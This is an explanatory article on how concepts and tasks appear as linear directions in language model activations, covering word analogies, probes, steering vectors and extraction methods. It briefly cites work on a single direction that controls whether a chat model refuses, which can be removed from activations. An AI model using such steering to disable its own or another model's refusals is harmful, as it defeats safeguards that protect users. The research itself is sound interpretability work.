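# Linear representation of concepts and tasks in language model activations

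## Activations, directions and learning from examples

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Its intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations. Each list is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Much research suggests that parts of this space have a simple geometry, in which an abstract concept such as positive sentiment, or a task such as translating into French, often corresponds to a direction. Researchers use these directions to identify what a model represents, and they shift activations along them to change its output.

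### From text to probabilities

Language models are trained mostly to predict the next token. The model receives a passage, such as "The best pet is a", and training adjusts its weights (the stored numbers that determine its computations) so that it gives more probability to continuations like "dog" and "cat". Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use this example in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* and add that the training objective doesn't specify how a model meets it. Finding out how requires examining the model's internal computations.

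Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A lookup table gives each token a starting vector, called its embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) puts the number of layers at 12 to 96 or more. The vector's length is the same at every layer. The original 2017 transformer used 512 numbers per token, and Llama-2-7b, a Meta model with about seven billion weights, uses 4,096.

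Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received. The running total is called the residual stream. After any layer, a token's vector is therefore its original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, but whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Here, an "activation" means the residual-stream vector for one token at one layer.

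A layer has two parts. The feedforward part works on each token's vector separately, while the attention heads carry information from one token to another. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", four words before it, so something must bring the plural forward. An attention head does this in four steps:

1. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value.
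2. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, by dot product (multiply matching entries, then sum).
3. It turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one.
4. It takes the weighted sum of the values, and a further matrix converts the result into an update for the current token's residual stream.

A layer has many attention heads that run in parallel. Elhage and colleagues show that the usual textbook formula is equivalent to computing each head's output independently and adding the outputs, so a researcher can study a single head's contribution.

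After the last layer comes unembedding. The model has an unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the dot product of that vector with the final activation is the token's score, or logit. A function called softmax then makes the logits into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the vocabulary. With only three candidates, "dog" at 3, "cat" at 2 and "car" at 0, the probabilities come to about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Raise the logit of "cat" by one and "dog" and "cat" tie at 0.49 each.

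This last step is almost entirely linear. Ignoring a normalization that rescales the activation, adding a vector to the final activation shifts each token's logit by the dot product of that vector and the token's unembedding vector, regardless of the original activation. This is not guaranteed for a vector added at a middle layer, because it passes through all the remaining layers, which are not linear. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) warn against applying theorems about the last layer to other layers.

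### One activation, two readings

Suppose each activation in a toy model consists of two numbers, with the direction (1, 0) representing positive sentiment and (0, 1) representing French. A token in a favourable film review written in French has the activation (4, 3).

Projection measures how far a vector extends along a direction. For a direction of length one, it is the dot product, so this activation has a projection of 4 on sentiment and 3 on French. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The activation has length 5, the square root of 16 + 9, so its cosine similarity is 0.8 with sentiment and 0.6 with French.

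Vectors add entry by entry, so adding two units of French gives (4, 3) + (0, 2) = (4, 5). The French reading rises to 5 and the sentiment reading stays at 4, but the cosine with sentiment falls from 0.8 to about 0.62 because the vector has grown in the French direction. Whether an activation has become "less positive" can therefore depend on which measure is used.

The directions in this example are perpendicular, so moving along one does not change the reading along the other. If French lay along (0.6, 0.8) instead, adding two units of it would give (5.2, 4.6), unintentionally raising the sentiment reading from 4 to 5.2. Real models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions. A model can therefore store more concepts than it has dimensions (feature superposition), with some interference of this kind.

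### King minus man plus woman

The idea that directions might represent meaning became popular before transformers existed. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied a recurrent network, an older type of language model that reads words one at a time and keeps a summary of the sentence. They found that its word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context, differed by roughly the same offset for pairs of words in the same relation. For example, king − man + woman gave a vector very close to the one for queen.

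They turned this into a test. To answer "a is to b as c is to ?", they computed b − a + c from the words' vectors and picked the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. On 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as good : better :: rough : ?, their best vectors got 39.6% right, where guessing would get a small fraction of one percent. The regularity was uneven, with scores of 62% for verbs and 24% for adjectives.

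A year later, *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) introduced a method of the same name that builds word vectors from counts of which words occur near which. The method was designed so that differences between vectors would carry meaning. For example, "solid" occurs near "ice" about nine times as often as near "steam", and training pushes the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" to reflect ratios like that one. GloVe answered 75.0% of the 19,544 questions in what is now widely known as the Google analogy test correctly.

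That test covers few relations. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, point out that country-capital pairs make up more than half of its semantic questions. They built a broader benchmark, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. GloVe's average accuracy on BATS was 28.5%.

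People often compare this figure with the original 75%, but the two come from vectors trained on different text. Gladkova and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they ran their own GloVe vectors on both tests. The same vectors scored 80.4% on Google's test and 28.5% on BATS. The model also mattered, since vectors from an older matrix method, with the same number of dimensions and the same training text, scored 49.9% and 15.9%.

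Most of the drop comes from particular kinds of relation. ACL's *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)*, a results page of the Association for Computational Linguistics, breaks the accuracy down for a very similar GloVe model and for skip-gram, one of the methods in the word2vec software:

| Type of relation | Example | GloVe | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student : students | 59.9% | 61.0% |
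| Word formation | life : lifeless | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| Word meaning | sofa : couch | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| World knowledge | Athens : Greece | 31.5% | 26.5% |

The successes also need scrutiny, because the standard procedure excludes the three words in the question as possible answers. When Linzen (2016) allowed them in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the word nearest to the computed vector was one of those three in 98% of cases. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) also allowed every word as an answer, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News text. In the famous example, the word nearest to king − man + woman was king, with queen second, and accuracy on plurals fell from 86% to under 5%. Linzen also ignored the offset and returned the nearest neighbour of the third word. This solved 70% of the plural questions, since words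 like "banana" and "bananas" already lie close together.

So a high analogy score can overstate how consistent the offsets are. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) measured directly whether offsets within a relation are parallel more often than expected by chance, and reported scores between 0.54 and 0.85 on BATS relations, where 0.5 is chance. Analogy scores can also understate what the vectors contain, because a single subtraction may miss some of the information. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025), GloVe vectors reached 54% on word formation with a solving method that uses a trained classifier instead of a single offset.

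The same dependence appears in modern language models, where the result also depends on which part of the activation one looks at. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, repeated the word arithmetic inside Llama-2-7b. They fed the model short phrases such as "She travelled to Athens", took the activation at the last token, and checked whether Athens − Greece + China had Beijing as its nearest neighbour among the words in the task. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was 47% on raw activations. It rose to 80% when they first passed the activations through the combined weights of 80 attention heads that copy word meanings, which filters out much of the information about spelling and similar features. For relations that change a word's spelling, such as "code" to "coding", filtering through heads that copy exact tokens worked better.

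Lee and colleagues conclude from the GloVe results that whether linear structure appears depends on the model, the relation and the test set. A claim that "models represent concepts linearly" is not very informative without all three and, for a transformer, the layer.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Word arithmetic needs a person to do the subtracting. A language model can pick up a relation from text alone. Given the prompt

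hot → cold, up → down, day →

a capable model continues with "night". This is in-context learning: the model performs a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A "task" here means the rule that takes each input to its output, in this case "give the opposite". The prompt never names the rule. Researchers call a prompt with five worked examples five-shot, and one with none zero-shot.

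Examples help a model identify a task partly by ruling out other tasks. "Hot → cold" on its own fits "give the opposite", but it also fits "name another temperature" and "give a word one letter longer". Adding "up → down" rules out the last two. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) proposes how this might happen inside a model. In this proposal, each example activates several subspaces, one for each kind of information associated with its words, and as examples accumulate, the subspaces they share with the final query come to dominate.

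For some tasks, the results fit fairly well with the idea that the model then adds the right offset to the last word, as the 2013 researchers did. In the Llama-2-7b experiments, filtered arithmetic on capital cities was as accurate as the model itself with five examples. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which adding a "get the capital" vector to the vector for Poland or China produced the right city.

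Adding a fixed vector cannot turn every word into its opposite. If adding v turns hot into cold and cold into hot, then adding it twice returns to hot, so 2v = 0 and v is zero. Feucht and colleagues expect parallelogram arithmetic to fail on opposites for this reason. Yet models do complete the prompt above, so whatever represents "give the opposite" in the activations must do something other than shift every word by the same vector. It could, for example, indicate which rule applies, with later layers carrying it out.

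Researchers call such a representation a task vector: an activation from a prompt with examples that makes the model do the same task when they insert it into a prompt without them. Unfortunately the name has a second, unrelated use. In work on merging models, a task vector is a difference between weights. One takes a model, trains it further on a task (fine-tuning), and subtracts the old weights from the new:

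τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

Adding several such differences to the original weights can give one model the skills of several fine-tuned ones.

Weight differences and activations are vectors in different spaces. In Llama-2-7b, a weight difference has about seven billion entries and an activation has 4,096. Adding a weight difference changes the model for every prompt until someone subtracts it, whereas inserting an activation affects only that run. The two are easy to confuse because researchers add and subtract both and call this arithmetic, but a result about one is not evidence about the other. From here on, "task vector" means the activation.

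## What it means for a concept to be represented linearly

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" covers several claims of different strength. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used it in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers used it to justify a method, such as a linear probe (a linear classifier or regression trained to read a concept from activations), without testing the claim. A 2022 paper on toy neural networks popularized the phrase by stating that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. That statement does not specify how many features are represented this way or what it means for a feature to be represented as a direction.

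### All features or only some

In a 2024 essay that Lee and colleagues discuss, Lewis Smith distinguished between the strong claim that every feature a network uses is a direction and the weak claim that some features are.

A single counterexample refutes the strong version, and researchers have found several. For example, some models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that a feature can have several dimensions and still be linear. A strong version that allowed small subspaces as well as single directions would be consistent with this example, because a circle lies in a plane.

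The weak version, by contrast, claims only that some features are represented linearly, so one success proves it and no failure can refute it. A success also reveals little about the next case. One study may test gender by turning "king" into "queen", and another by looking at how a model continues "I asked the nurse a question, and". Both features are called gender, but finding a direction for the first is no evidence of a direction for the second. Results may also not carry over to new models, because each model has its own activation space. Although the weak version is almost certainly true, it is almost useless as a premise for work on a particular feature in a particular model.

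### Three senses of "direction"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that calling a feature a direction can mean three things, even for one feature in one model. They define a concept as anything about the output that can vary on its own, such as its language or the sex of the person it describes. A counterfactual pair is two words that differ in only one concept, like "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Sex and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because an English word can't change to both French and Russian at once.

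Write h for the model's final activation and u(y) for the unembedding vector of word y. The three senses are then:

1. Subspace: the differences between counterfactual pairs all point the same way. That is, u(queen) − u(king) = αr and u(woman) − u(man) = α′r, where r is one shared direction and α and α′ are positive numbers.
2. Measurement: a linear probe on h gives the log-odds of the concept, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of its two values.
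3. Intervention: adding some vector s to h changes the probability of the concept and leaves separable concepts alone.

The first sense implies the second. In the ratio of two softmax probabilities the denominators cancel, which leaves

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·u(queen) − h·u(king) = α(h·r)

So the shared direction r is itself a probe. The same r works for "man" and "woman" and for "roi" and "reine", with a different α for each pair. A probe trained on labelled text may well find a different direction. If the French passages in its training data were mostly about men, it could use signs of French as evidence that a passage is about a man, whereas r comes from word pairs and doesn't reflect that correlation.

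Intervention starts from pairs of contexts instead of pairs of words. The model's predictions after "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," should differ only in sex. Suppose the activations for all such pairs differ along one direction s. Park and colleagues prove that s·r is then positive and that s is orthogonal to the reading direction of every separable concept. By the formula above, adding s to h raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged.

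We can therefore read the concept using a direction shared among words, and change it using a direction shared among contexts. Nothing so far requires these two directions, r and s, to be the same vector.

### The causal inner product

In the earlier toy example with positive sentiment along (1, 0) and French along (0.6, 0.8), adding the French direction also raised the sentiment reading. A steering vector that changes only the French reading must have a dot product of zero with (1, 0). The vector (0, 1.25) works, since it raises the French reading by 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 and leaves the sentiment reading unchanged. The equivalent vector for changing only sentiment is (1, −0.75). In ordinary geometry, the direction for reading a concept differs from the direction for changing it whenever the reading directions are not perpendicular.

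Park and colleagues unify them by changing how angles are measured. The model's probabilities depend on h only through its dot products with the unembedding vectors. If we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the inverse transpose of A, those dot products stay the same. The model's predictions are then identical, but the angles between its unembedding vectors can change. Training therefore gives no reason to treat the ordinary angle between French and sentiment as the right one.

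Their principle for choosing is that causally separable concepts should be perpendicular. An inner product generalizes the dot product by putting a matrix in the middle:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb

A causal inner product, defined by a matrix M, is one in which the reading directions of any two separable concepts have an inner product of zero. In the toy example, the matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125) meets this condition. Multiplying it by the two reading directions gives the clean steering vectors, (1, −0.75) for sentiment and (0, 1.25) for French. The general theorem is that a concept's steering vector s equals Mr, up to a positive scale, where r is its reading direction. Once M is known, a researcher can compute a steering vector from word pairs alone, without finding sentences that differ in a single respect.

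The theorem has a demanding premise. Each concept needs 4,095 others in Llama-2-7b, all separable from it, whose directions together with its own span the space. Nobody can list that many, so Park and colleagues estimate M from the vocabulary. They assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its reading on one concept carries no information about its reading on a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for instance, doesn't help anyone guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. This still leaves one free number per dimension, and they had no principle for setting those, so they took the simplest option:

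M = Cov(u)⁻¹

Cov(u), the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, measures how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together across the vocabulary. Statisticians call the corresponding change of coordinates whitening.

They tested this on Llama-2-7b with 27 concepts, of which 22 came from BATS, four were pairs of languages and one contrasted common words with rarer synonyms. For each concept, they averaged the differences over all word pairs except one and checked whether the omitted pair's difference pointed the same way. For 26 of the 27 concepts, counterfactual pairs lined up much better than random pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part.

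The French-to-Spanish direction, computed only from word pairs, also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male-to-female direction did not. Without steering, the model most often continued "Long live the" with "king". Adding the male-to-female vector at increasing strength made "queen" the top continuation and eventually moved "king" out of the top five.

The log-odds formula and the covariance recipe describe the final activation and don't carry over to middle layers, because both rely on the softmax step. This is a problem because most experiments find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment on a 28-layer model in which probing and steering for traits such as sycophancy and refusal worked best at layer 15. They also point out that part of the argument holds at any layer: adding αv to an activation raises its reading along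 v by α‖v‖². However, a change in the reading doesn't guarantee any change in the output.

Relying on word pairs is also limiting. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) observe that "The earth is flat" is false even though none of its individual words is, so truthfulness has no counterfactual word pair. Pairs can also be ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in sex, but also in first letter and in rank in a deck of cards. Nguyen and Leng instead compare activations on whole contrasting prompts.

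### Right angles in high dimensions

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the framework to features without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". Ideally, every animal word has the same dot product with the animal vector, and every other word has a dot product of zero. If the dot products differed among animal words, making animals more probable would also favour some animals over others.

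The animal vector should then be perpendicular to the difference between the mammal vector and the animal vector. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the cosine between such pairs was close to zero across 593 noun categories from WordNet, a dictionary organized as a hierarchy. Steering gave similar results. Adding the plant-to-animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by an average of only −0.06, though individual word pairs varied, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

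Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objected that right angles like these occur almost everywhere. Two random unit vectors in n dimensions have an average dot product of zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n, about 0.022 in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening pushes word vectors even closer to perpendicular.

The clearest illustration from Golechha and colleagues is a vocabulary of six letters in six dimensions, where whitening can make all six vectors exactly perpendicular. A made-up category, "blegg", that contains a, b and c can be given the vector (a + b + c)/3. The dot product of this vector with a − (a + b + c)/3 is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so a meaningless category passes the test. The effect is only approximate in Gemma-2B, which has far more tokens than dimensions, but they still found the same geometry for categories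 of random words and for a random, untrained unembedding matrix. Words for joy were also roughly perpendicular to sadness, where they expected a negative cosine.

Park and colleagues responded with controls. In one, they replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from zero. Lee and colleagues consider this control nearly uninformative, and the arithmetic supports them. If a child vector c and a random vector p are roughly perpendicular, then (c − p)·p is about −‖p‖². If the two vectors also have equal length, the cosine between c − p and p is about −0.71, regardless of what the words mean.

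A better control shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, so that a word's vector no longer reflected its meaning, but kept the category lists. The shuffled vectors also produced right angles at first, because every word in a subcategory also belongs to its parent. The researchers then estimated each category's vector from its own random 70% of words, so that the parent's sample no longer included every word in the subcategory's. The real vectors stayed nearly perpendicular, while the shuffled ones moved to a cosine of about −0.2, many times larger in size than the 0.022 expected by chance. This is good evidence that the angles partly reflect meaning.

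The dispute about joy and sadness is less settled. A member of Park's team replied to an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, that the plot did not use an estimated vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated, their cosine was 0.22. The team also argued that some contexts make both sad and joyful words more likely, so the two need not be opposites. The critics were still concerned about steering, because subtracting such a sadness vector would not add joy.

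Near-zero cosines alone, such as those the 2023 study found between most of its concepts, are therefore weak evidence that a model represents concepts separately. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports right angles between parents and child differences at every layer. This would extend the pattern beyond the last layer, but overlapping word lists can also produce right angles.

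### Readable is not the same as used

Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a feature forms in the activations, where a linear probe can read it, from the claim that later layers use the feature to produce the output. Researchers often conflate the two. A probe can establish only the first, because the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers added, so an activation can hold plenty of information that no later layer uses. To establish the second, a researcher has to change the activation and check that the output changes accordingly.

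A failed linear probe is also limited evidence, because the information may be present in a form that only a non-linear probe can read.

Their own definition builds in this distinction. Fix a model, a location l in it, a feature f and a distribution D of inputs. The feature has a linear representation at l if some matrix W and offset b satisfy

E[ loss( W·h(x) + b, f(x) ) ] ≤ ε

where h(x) is the activation at l for input x, f(x) is the correct value of the feature, E is the average over inputs drawn from D, and ε is a tolerance. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then ε = 0.05 requires a linear probe that is right at least 95% of the time. The second half of the definition covers use: the model uses the representation if a specified change to it produces the corresponding change in the output.

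This replaces one vague hypothesis with many small ones, each of which an experiment can refute. Researchers still have to choose the tolerance ε, and they need to do so before the experiment, because a probe with 92% accuracy passes at ε = 0.1 but fails at ε = 0.05.

The definition also sets a looser requirement for a probe than the 2023 framework does. An ordinary probe can learn any weights and any threshold, whereas Park and colleagues' measurement uses the direction that the word pairs share. So although a direction shared by word pairs guarantees that some probe will succeed at the last layer, a successful probe does not guarantee that word pairs share a direction, or that adding the probe's weights to an activation will change the output.

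### Steps and rulers

Yao and colleagues argue that a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of object. A steering vector is a step from one activation to another, as is a difference of means, which is the average activation on examples with a concept minus the average on examples without it. A probe's weights are a rule for turning an activation into a number. In Llama-2-7b, probe weights and steering vectors are both lists of 4,096 numbers, so researchers routinely compare them by cosine similarity or add one to an activation in place of the other.

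Displacements and probes transform differently when the coordinates change. Suppose the displacement and the probe are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1, and we double the first coordinate of every activation. The activation (4, 3) becomes (8, 3), and the displacement becomes (2, 1). The probe has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings as before, such as 7 for this activation. The cosine between the displacement and the probe is now 0.8, although the activations carry the same information. In general, if activations change from h to Ah + t, then a displacement v becomes Av and a probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw.

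The equation s = Mr converts a probe r into a displacement s. Yao and colleagues prove that no conversion rule is consistent under every invertible A, except the useless one that sends every probe to zero. A conversion requires an inner product, and the causal inner product is one proposed choice.

Different statements survive different changes of coordinates:

| Permitted change | What keeps its meaning |
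|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Equal offsets, the dimension of a subspace, whether a linear probe with an offset can read a feature |
| Rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling, plus a shift | All of the above, and the angle between two directions |
| Rotation and reflection, plus a shift | All of the above, and distances and the size of a steering vector |

If the word analogy king − man + woman = queen held exactly, it would hold in any of these coordinate systems. But the usual test picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to king − man + woman, and its answer can change when the same vector is added to every word vector.

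Researchers can switch between levels within a single study without mentioning it. Yao and colleagues' main example is the 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that one direction controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Arditi's team computed a difference of means and used it successfully in two ways. They added it to activations, which depends on its length, and they removed each activation's component along it, which depends only on the line it spans. Neither step is a mistake, but together they don't establish a single object, because the first result concerns a vector and the second a line.

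Researchers are only partly free to choose which changes to permit. Inside a standard attention head, one can multiply all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose. This preserves every query-key dot product and the model's outputs, but changes the cosines between keys. Those cosines therefore depend on which weights implement the function the model computes. The multiplication does not affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to doubt cosines there.

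One reply is that researchers study a particular set of weights, whose geometry is real. Yao and colleagues accept this, but then the finding applies only to that training run until someone repeats it with others. Some linear properties may hold more widely. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, these properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

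### The Othello model

Othello-GPT gives these definitions a practical test. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small transformer to continue transcripts of Othello games with legal moves. Its input was only the list of moves, not the state of the board. To read the board from its activations, they trained a separate two-layer network for each of the 64 squares to classify the square as black, white or empty, as *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes. These non-linear probes were accurate but linear probes did poorly, which looked like a counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis.

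*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) changed the labels from black or white to whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. In Lee and colleagues' summary, linear probes for black or white scored 62 to 75%, and linear probes for "mine" or "yours" reached 99% at the fourth layer.

Labelling discs as "mine" or "yours" carries the same information as labelling them black or white, if you know whose turn it is. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour is then m × t, where +1 means black and −1 means white. No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, so a linear probe can't recover colour from m and t, but a small neural network can.

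The result also depends on which positions are tested. If the test included only positions with Black to move, t would always be +1 and the two labellings would coincide, so a linear probe for black or white should do as well as one for "mine" or "yours". Under Lee and colleagues' definition, changing either the feature or the data can therefore change whether the representation counts as linear, even if the model and layer stay the same.

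The new feature was more than an excuse for the earlier failure because it came with a definite prediction that could have failed. Without such a prediction, defenders of the weak version could blame any failure on a badly chosen feature. The researchers also tested whether the model used the feature. By adding vectors to the activations, they changed the model's representation of the board and could accurately control its moves.

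Even in this simple setting, a model may not use information that a linear probe can read from its activations. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeated the experiment on smaller models. A one-layer model played legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read the board from its activations. But changing that representation showed that the one-layer model didn't rely on it to choose moves, while a four-layer model did.

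## How a concept direction is extracted

To begin most extraction methods, a researcher collects texts that have a concept and texts that lack it, runs both sets through the model, and saves the activations at one layer. The methods differ in how they turn those activations into a direction, and two of them can produce quite different directions from the same data.

### Difference of means

The simplest method averages each set and subtracts:

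v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for activations on texts with the concept and h⁻ for activations on texts without it. The method needs labels but no training, and the only choices are the layer and the tokens to read. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied short statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They found that the activation at the full stop carries information about the whole statement, so they used that activation. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) averaged activations over all tokens instead.

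Subtraction removes only what the two sets have in common on average. If the true statements were mostly about Europe and the false ones mostly about Asia, v would partly be a direction for continents.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) reduces this problem by using matched pairs. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built each pair from the same multiple-choice question followed by two different answer letters, so the two prompts differ in a single token. They averaged the differences in activations over hundreds of pairs and steered the model by adding the result at every token after the prompt.

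Pairing prompts helps because the text shared by each pair is the same in both sets. It doesn't change the result of the arithmetic, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Nguyen and Leng's variant does depend on the pairing, because it rescales each difference to length one before summing so that a few large differences don't dominate.

Writing matched pairs of prompts by hand is slow. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) automates the process for pairs of related words. For "bank" and "treasury", both prompts include clues that fit either word, such as "money" and "finance". Each prompt also includes clues that fit only its own word, such as "teller" for a bank and "bonds" for a treasury.

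### Linear probes

A logistic-regression probe models the probability that an activation h has the concept as

P(concept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

and training picks the weights w and offset b that give the correct labels the highest probability. The weights w are then the direction. The texts need labels but don't have to come in pairs. When *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared probes on true and false statements, logistic regression and another linear classifier, the support vector machine, were the most accurate. Difference of means did reasonably well.

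The most accurate direction for classifying is often not the direction in which the concept shifts activations. Suppose activations have two coordinates and two equally common classes with means (0, 0) and (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates vary with a variance of 1 and have a covariance of 0.8, so the covariance matrix is

Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]

The difference of means is δ = (1, 0), so the concept affects only the first coordinate. The best linear classifier, if the classes are normally distributed, has weights

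w = Σ⁻¹δ = (2.78, −2.22)

which point along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from δ.

Within each class, the second coordinate tends to be high when the first is high, so it contains information about the noise in the first even though it contains none about the class on its own. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first removes much of this shared noise. The variance within each class falls from 1 to 0.36, while the gap between the class means stays at 1. With a threshold halfway between the means, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%.

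The same correction makes steering worse. Adding (1, 0) moves the average activation without the concept exactly onto the average activation with it. Adding (0.61, −0.49), a multiple of the classifier's weights, changes the classifier's score by the same amount, so the classifier scores the result like an average positive example. But the activation has moved only 61% of the way along the first coordinate, and it has also moved along the second, which the concept doesn't affect. If later layers read the concept from the first coordinate, the steering will be weaker than the probe's score suggests.

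Marks and Tegmark observed this in LLaMA-2-13B. They extracted directions from statements about cities and scaled each one so that adding it to an average false statement's activations would give the statement the same score on that direction's probe as an average true one. They then applied the directions to statements about Spanish words and measured how confidently the model labelled each statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". Adding the difference-of-means direction to false statements closed 77% of the gap in this measure between false and true statements, and subtracting it from true statements closed 90%. The logistic-regression direction closed only 13% and 19%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference between the methods nearly disappeared. The difference-of-means direction closed 58% and 89% of the gap, and the logistic-regression direction closed 55% and 99%.

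The tilt can also hurt classification on new data, because it relies on the correlation in the data it was fitted to. If the covariance in the example drops from 0.8 to 0 on a new topic, the tilted classifier's accuracy falls to 65%, while the plain difference of means stays at 69%. Marks and Tegmark therefore multiplied by Σ⁻¹ only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements.

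In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested the distinction on image classifiers, where they could add a concept to an image and measure its true direction. For example, they stamped dates onto photographs of skin lesions and recorded how each image's activation changed. Classifier weights separated stamped from unstamped images better, but the difference of means was closer to the true direction in every convolutional layer. Classifier weights also changed with the scale of the coordinates and the strength of regularization, a penalty on large weights.

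It is possible to recover the difference of means from a classifier's weights. Brain-imaging researchers use a rule from Haufe and colleagues, which *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies to support vector machines:

a = Σw

In the example, Σ(1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0), which points along δ again. This is consistent with Yao and colleagues' proof that no fixed rule converts probes into displacements under every change of coordinates, because the rule here also uses the covariance of the data, which changes with the coordinates.

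### Principal components of differences

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The best-known version for language models is linear artificial tomography (LAT). As Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a researcher puts each text into a template that asks about the amount of a concept in it and saves the activation at the last token. The researcher then subtracts activations in pairs to get differences d₁, d₂ and so on, and takes the unit vector v that maximizes

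Σᵢ (v·dᵢ)²

This method needs pairs, but they don't have to be labeled. Without labels, the sign of the direction v is arbitrary, so someone has to check whether v or −v points toward more of the concept.

Standard PCA software first subtracts the average of its inputs. If every input is an activation with the concept minus its paired activation without it, that average is the difference of means, so the software removes what the researcher wants to find. Randomizing the order of subtraction within each pair avoids this.

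The greater risk is that the concept isn't what varies most. In the two-coordinate example, take pairs with one random activation from each class, in random order. The quantity to maximize is then set by the matrix 2Σ + δδᵀ, whose leading direction is (1, 0.74). Both PCA and the classifier miss δ by a similar angle but on opposite sides, because PCA follows the shared noise and the classifier cancels it:

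| Method | Direction | Angle from δ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0° | 69% |
| Best linear classifier | (1, −0.8) | −39° | 80% |
| PCA of random pairs | (1, 0.74) | 36° | 62% |

PCA works much better with closely matched pairs. If the two activations in a pair share most of their noise, subtracting one from the other cancels the shared part, and the leading direction moves towards δ.

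Yao and colleagues also point out that PCA, unlike difference of means, has to compare variances in different directions, so its result depends on how the coordinates are scaled.

### Sparse autoencoders

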